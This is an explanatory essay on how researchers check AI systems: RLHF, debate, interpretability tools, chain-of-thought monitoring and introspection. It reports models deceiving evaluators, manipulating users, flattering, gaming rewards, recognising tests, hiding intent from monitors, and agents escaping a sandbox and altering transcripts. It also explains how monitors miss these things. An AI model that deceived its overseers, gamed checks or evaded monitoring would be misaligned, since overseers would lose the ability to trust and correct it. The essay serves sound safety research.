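Where no better check exists, developers often ask people which answers they prefer and train the model to produce more like those, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human approval is then the check, and a model can learn to win it without getting better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, and the researchers knew which answers were correct.

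After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes invented or cherry-picked evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had told the models to mislead. The evaluators might have done better with unlimited time, but most chatbot users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

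Later work found that the effect can be selective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who inspected a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

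OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

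### Debate and easier-to-check answers

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping a human judge by having two AI systems, both more knowledgeable than the judge, argue for opposing answers. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so the honest side should tend to win.

For example, suppose two systems disagree about the result of 1,024 steps of arithmetic, which the judge has no time to repeat. The judge asks both for the value at step 512. If they disagree there, the first half contains an error, and if they agree, the second half does. Ten rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can work out by hand. As long as one of the systems is honest, checking that step is enough for the judge to reach the right answer.

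Experiments with ordinary questions have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without help, and AI judges did so 76% of the time, against 48%. Much of the benefit may have come from the debaters' access to the story, since they could show the judge verified quotations from it. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on mathematics and logic questions, where the debaters' advantage was skill.

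Debate can also fail in principle. Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible parts. At least one part must be wrong, but neither side can find out which, so the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side can still win, as long as the correct argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in how probable its parts are. It is hard to say whether arguments about energy policy or military strategy meet that condition.

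Another approach is to train the system to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a larger model for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

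Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately. They judged the sneaky ones less accurately, so the same procedure also produced a model better at deceiving people. The helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, so a developer has to give up some accuracy to get answers that people can check. The verifier also learned from problems whose answers the researchers already knew, but nobody has an answer key for the questions on which users most need help.

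## What does looking inside a model establish?

When nobody can check a system's answer, researchers can still examine the computation that produced it. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record all of its activations, and interpretability methods turn some of those numbers into statements such as "the model treats this conversation as a test". Such findings might be used to argue that a mechanism is present in the model, that it caused a particular output, or that the model contains no dangerous mechanism. Current methods can give good evidence for the first two claims, but they can't establish that dangerous mechanisms are absent, which is what people deciding whether to trust a system would most like to know.

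### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. They collect conversations of both kinds, run the model on each and record the activations at one layer, a list $h$ of several thousand numbers. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

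is close to 1 for tests and close to 0 for real use. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also classifies new conversations correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds.

A probe may detect something other than what the researchers had in mind. If the tests in their collection were tidier than the real conversations, a probe could score well by detecting tidiness, so they need to try it on untidy tests and tidy real requests. Even a probe that passes shows only that the information is present, and that information may make no difference to the model's output. For example, a spam filter's activations might reveal an email's language even if the filter treats all languages alike.

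Probes use little enough compute to run on everything a model reads and writes. Their main weakness is that researchers must decide in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it, which they can't do for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose beforehand which concepts to look for. They developed the method because single units of a network often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one unit of an image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores each concept as a pattern across many units, so that each unit is part of several patterns.

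A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations $h$ as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum small:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

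The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The other term penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have a language model do so. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

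These names are hypotheses about what the features represent, and the features don't capture everything in the model's activations. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with ones rebuilt from those features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore missed much of what GPT-4 uses to predict text well.

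The Jacobian lens, another tool, also has gaps. Researchers calculate how small changes in the activations at an intermediate layer affect what comes later, average this over many positions in many texts, and use the result to read out the concepts at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the measurements at some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. A version that mostly discards the poor measurements more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary, but it shows that a concept can be missing from a reading because of the tool.

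### Circuit tracing

A list of active features describes one moment in the computation. Circuit tracing shows how features affect one another and the output. Researchers replace part of the network with a stand-in made of sparse features, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output word. They remove the weak links and draw the rest as an attribution graph.

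In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model worked out the state before answering. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

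### Natural language autoencoders

The most readable method so far dates from May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. They made two extra copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, takes the activations at a single point and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the average rebuilding error:

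$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The idea is that a description with no bearing on the activations would give the reconstructor nothing to work with.

The untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received activations as input. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of text passages by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. They measured success by the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions captured:

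$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so guessing the average every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in this training requires the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code that looks like English. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

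The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. They suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

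However, the descriptions often included false details about the text the model was reading, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly the same throughout training. When the model was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, for instance, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the text contained no such line. Claims were more often right when they concerned broad themes or recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they have no such text for checking a claim about what the model was thinking.

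### What a causal test adds

To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description so that it referred to a mouse instead, changing related words such as "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations at that one point:

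$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a "mouse" pattern could make any model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. This made odd answers much more common and had a larger effect than adding a random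 pattern to the activations. The edit named no number, so it seems to have altered something the model was using to choose. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

These tests support only narrow claims about cause. If adding a pattern produces a behaviour, the pattern can cause it. To show that the pattern did cause the behaviour in a given case, researchers have to weaken the pattern and see the behaviour disappear, and even then another mechanism may produce the same behaviour elsewhere. A representation can also exist but have little influence on what the model does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will steer the model.

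Combining methods can prevent a serious misreading. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The text descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and they also mentioned deception. An attribution graph confirmed the advance calculation. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than features for the tool's 92 did. The references to deception appeared only at the misreported number, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. Someone who had read only one description might have reported a deceptive plan.

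### Models that recognise tests without saying so

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can build up a misleading record. Researchers can use interpretability to look for cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, and to estimate how much this affects its behaviour.

In 2025, Anthropic examined and altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's system card reports that, on tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or suspicious content were among those that grew stronger over training. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* recounts that the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% when Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the activations. Disturbing a model's activations might itself cause some bad behaviour, so 8% is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, but the result is a good reason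 to doubt the original 0%.

Researchers used natural language autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning did not mention any suspicion that the scenario was staged, but the text descriptions of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

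To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points in each response and generated a description for each. A separate model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Its verdicts agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they also judged by hand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

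The researchers compared 16 tests with several kinds of ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those the model's text contained no stated suspicion.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurements changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers strengthened the model's internal pattern for being tested, and less often when they weakened it. When they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, the rate of these mentions fell or stayed the same in all 11 cases, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results, together with the contrast between tests and real use, make it hard to dismiss the descriptions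 as invention.

The percentages mean much less because they depend on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a response. If a verbalizer falsely mentioned a test in one description in a thousand, independently each time, that rule would flag about 5% of responses ($1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$). The method can also miss clear signs of awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than appeared in the model's written reasoning, mainly because the 50 random points often missed the relevant passage. Even descriptions of words right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

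### Can anyone understand the whole network?

For years, the most ambitious aim of interpretability was to reverse-engineer a network completely. Two leading teams have since moved away from that aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned to problems where it could measure progress on present-day models. Their opening example was the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which did not require a complete account of the network. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already given up on the larger aim. The introduction to his interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes the most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

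*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team used to focus on decomposing networks into understandable parts and explaining how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic's models had attempted cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text see less of that reasoning.

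Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, thinks the field became pessimistic because it misread its early evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that a network's neurons are mostly understandable without a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He re-examined some examples he had helped to discover, which had persuaded researchers of superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that one of them, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, turned out to respond to a V shape they share.

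Cammarata also retrained the image-recognition network these examples came from, using design improvements that engineers had since introduced for other reasons. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. In the retrained one, which had the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them did. He found that neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Superposition would predict that smaller networks pack unrelated things together.

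His estimate for language models comes from an initial study of Qwen3-32B. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he counts each direction as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

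Whether a neuron has one job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and says the percentages change with the threshold for weak activity. He explains that neurons grow offshoots during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That is plausible, but a researcher willing to trace such histories could find a common theme in almost any collection of things a neuron responds to. A stricter test would be to have someone who knows only the neuron's name predict how active it will be on new text.

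Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying heavily on a single score. Critics quoted in *Media Monitor* are more skeptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

The 90% and the 0.01% are less contradictory than they look, because naming every part of a model doesn't explain how the parts work together. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. If Cammarata is right, between 65,000 and 130,000 of those poles are still unexplained. The other poles have names, but a name mostly describes what makes a neuron active, not what its activity does later in the model, in combination with thousands of other neurons and with the attention mechanism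 that moves information between words. A plan to deceive someone could be built from neurons for beliefs, goals and polite phrasing, all harmless and correctly named.

If his hypothesis held up, researchers could study a network's own neurons instead of a stand-in that loses part of the computation, which would remove one of the main sources of error. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

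### Why current methods can't show that a danger is absent

Researchers can show that a mechanism is present with one well-tested example, but to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism, they would have to rule one out at every layer, in every form and on every input. Activations show only what is active on the inputs researchers try. For example, a model might be trained to sabotage code whenever it sees a particular phrase. If researchers never use that phrase, the activations may contain no sign of the sabotage, so even a perfect reading of them could miss it.

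The readings are also incomplete. A natural language autoencoder that captures 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations leaves 20 to 40% undescribed, and a dangerous plan could make up a very small part of the total. A researcher could also miss the plan by reading the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automated rating system. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the rating system. Those from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits that resulted from it but not the rating system itself, so a researcher who read only that layer would have missed the motive.

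Some information might not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model cannot describe. They do not know how often this happens, but say it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far.

Wrong readings cause a different problem. Investigators have no reason to check a reading that describes an innocent thought, even if it is false. If a reading wrongly attributes a dangerous thought to the model, they waste time on it, but they can usually test it and find the mistake.

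Finally, natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations using a verbalizer, which is another large, opaque neural network. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given sentence, and its descriptions may include its own conclusions presented as the model's. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model under investigation, which would be worrying if that model were deceptive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt, so it may report honestly even when the original model would not. The argument is reasonable, but the reward applies to the description as a whole. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing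 false ones damaged the rebuilt activations less than removing true ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims to believe.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are much simpler and have less capacity to add information that isn't in the model. But as described above, probes detect only what researchers have labelled, and sparse autoencoders miss part of the model's computation.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda rejects an argument he used to accept, that interpretability will provide the decisive evidence. Its supporters argue that a deceptive AI could say anything its developers wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its own computation. Nanda agrees with them about the weaknesses of judging a model by its behaviour, but thinks they hold interpretability to a lower standard. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him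 as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "robust guarantees".

### Monitors that read activations

A tool may catch some dangers even if it can't rule out all of them. According to Lindsey, monitoring a model's activations can already help find problems that people would miss by reading only its text, but the methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

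Monitors also help only if someone runs them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that the investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. The main model was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers, and Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined its activations. Henry concedes that this was partly because the tools are immature. DeepMind's team had written in 2025 that most techniques struggled with long tasks in complex environments, like the one these agents were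 doing.

When misbehaviour is rare, a primary defence has to be very accurate. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves deliberate deception, and that a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. If a company blocked every flagged conversation, it would block about 105 innocent ones for each deceptive one. If it sent them to human reviewers instead, the reviewers would read about 10,000 conversations rather than a million, but they would never see five of the deceptive ones.

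## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be believed?

Reading a model's activations takes access to the model and specialised tools, but anyone can read what it writes about itself. Most models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and will also explain an answer afterwards if asked. Either account is faithful to the extent that it reports the computation that produced the answer. Researchers usually can't observe that computation in full, so they test faithfulness indirectly, by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the account mentions it.

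### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Some switches would have happened anyway, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic corrected for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Suppose that adding the hint makes a model switch to the hinted answer in a fraction $p$ of cases, and to some other answer in a fraction $q$. With $n$ options, there are $n-2$ other answers it could have switched to. If chance switches are spread evenly, the share of switches to C that the hint really caused is

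$$1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

With four options, $p = 25\%$ and $q = 10\%$, that share is 80%. Chen and colleagues took the rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint and divided it by this share, so that chance switches would not count against the model.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the hint was an answer that the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space.

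*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" and supports each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Another approach is to edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is spoiled, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

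### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

Copying an answer from a hint takes almost no work, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that harder tasks require a model to write down intermediate results. A standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each fragment of text, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to read back what it has written. Similarly, most people need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and the paper then shows their working.

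METR tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the hints harder to use. When a model had to reason in order to benefit from a hint, its chain of thought almost always showed that reasoning.

Written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is an incomplete explanation. Researchers call it monitorable if a person or another model can tell from it what the model is doing. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to continue work in which small actions had already compromised some research. Claude Mythos Preview continued compromising it in 7% of cases, against 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Mythos Preview's output in those cases was also much more likely to depart from its written reasoning. This suggests covert behaviour that someone who saw only the output could have missed.

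Written reasoning can also help distinguish a deliberate violation from a misunderstanding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the AI Security Institute in which the model faced difficult simulated hacking challenges. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, and it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning had correctly identified the messages as automated. From its actions alone, an evaluator could not have ruled out that it had mistaken the messages for approval.

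The argument from necessity covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore says that a safety case based on monitoring this reasoning needs tests of which dangerous tasks a model can do without it. The safety case covers less as the number of such tasks grows.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

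The set of tasks that models can do without reasoning in writing is growing quickly. GPT-6 Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured by how long they would take a person, may have grown about tenfold. Lindsey described the same trend at Anthropic in December 2026.

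OpenAI also measured how much a monitor could learn from Astra's reasoning. The monitor, another AI model, read the chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of true cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. The metric, g-mean², is by its name the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, which is their product:

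$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail, and OpenAI's results include examples of each. First, the reasoning may lack the information the monitor needs. This was the main problem with Astra, whose chains of thought were often very short or empty. Second, the reasoning may contain the information in a form that is hard to recognise. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. Third, the monitor may misread clear reasoning, as it did with some of Sol's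 honest attempts that looked suspicious.

Longer reasoning closed much of the gap, but not all of it. In a test that added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, and its private-looking reasoning was no more candid than those answers.

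Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions with an extra instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, only 1.7%. One question asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", with an instruction to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly.

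OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, and concluded that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning, such as a trivia question that a model can answer from memory. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* considers OpenAI's claims about Astra's inability to hide required reasoning unjustified. A failure to find hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than the measured rise in control, because testers would be most likely to miss reasoning that is well hidden.

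OpenAI does not know why control increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not the cause. The trade publication Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to an architecture called recurrent depth, in which more of the computation happens without text. If models generally adopted this architecture, the main premise of Korbak's argument would no longer hold, because a model could carry out long sequences of steps without writing them down.

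The decline also complicates OpenAI's case for releasing Astra, which was that it behaved better than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour in this simulation from the chain of thought, so a model whose reasoning revealed less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Tests that grade actions don't have this weakness. In one, Sol tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

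Developers could try to train models to keep their reasoning informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that this worked in several settings, including on models whose monitorability had already deteriorated, and that it was linked to greater faithfulness. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training. Punishing a model whenever its reasoning mentions something bad can make the reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained this way kept cheating on coding tasks but stopped writing about its intention to cheat.

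Anthropic also reads activations when it audits its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, these readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure does not show how often the model's text left out this awareness, or whether the model would have behaved worse if it had been unaware of the test.

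### Asking a model about itself

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model writes new text, and nothing forces that text to draw on the earlier computation. For example, Anthropic's circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 showed the model adding 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which isn't what the researchers saw in the activations.

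Models might still have some access to their own internal states. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, presents evidence that they do. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for many other words, which left a pattern specific to that concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 runs with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought.

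Naming the concept proves little by itself, as with the "mouse" edit to the couplet. Stronger evidence is that the model reported noticing something before it named the concept, and that it raised no false alarms. But even under the best conditions it missed about four in five injections, so a model's report that it notices nothing unusual is very weak evidence that nothing unusual is there.

Lindsey also tested whether a model could tell what it had meant to say. He inserted an out-of-place word at the start of its reply, then asked whether the model had intended it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. This is evidence of introspection, because the answer depended on the model's internal state, but the model's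 account of having chosen the word was false.

Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reproduced the 20% rate on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Performance collapsed when they changed the task format, for example by asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The same model could classify the strength of an injection with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It seems to have detected a disturbance more reliably than it could identify the content, which is what most users want when they ask a model for its reasons.

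### People also give mistaken reasons

People's explanations of their own behavior are less reliable than they feel. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

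Nisbett and Wilson also reported studies in which outsiders guessed what would influence people in a situation, and the guesses resembled the reasons the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a shared, sometimes correct theory of its usual causes instead of by observing their own minds. A language model has learned many such theories from human explanations, so its account of carrying the 1 could have come from any arithmetic book.

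In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that people manage to trust one another despite this. They ask for reasons, challenge them, pose hypothetical questions and check whether the answers stay consistent over time. Chater and Myers propose questioning AI systems in the same way, both before release and throughout their use. They acknowledge that people have some grounds for inferring one another's reasoning because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history. They also acknowledge that a deceptive system might pass every check.

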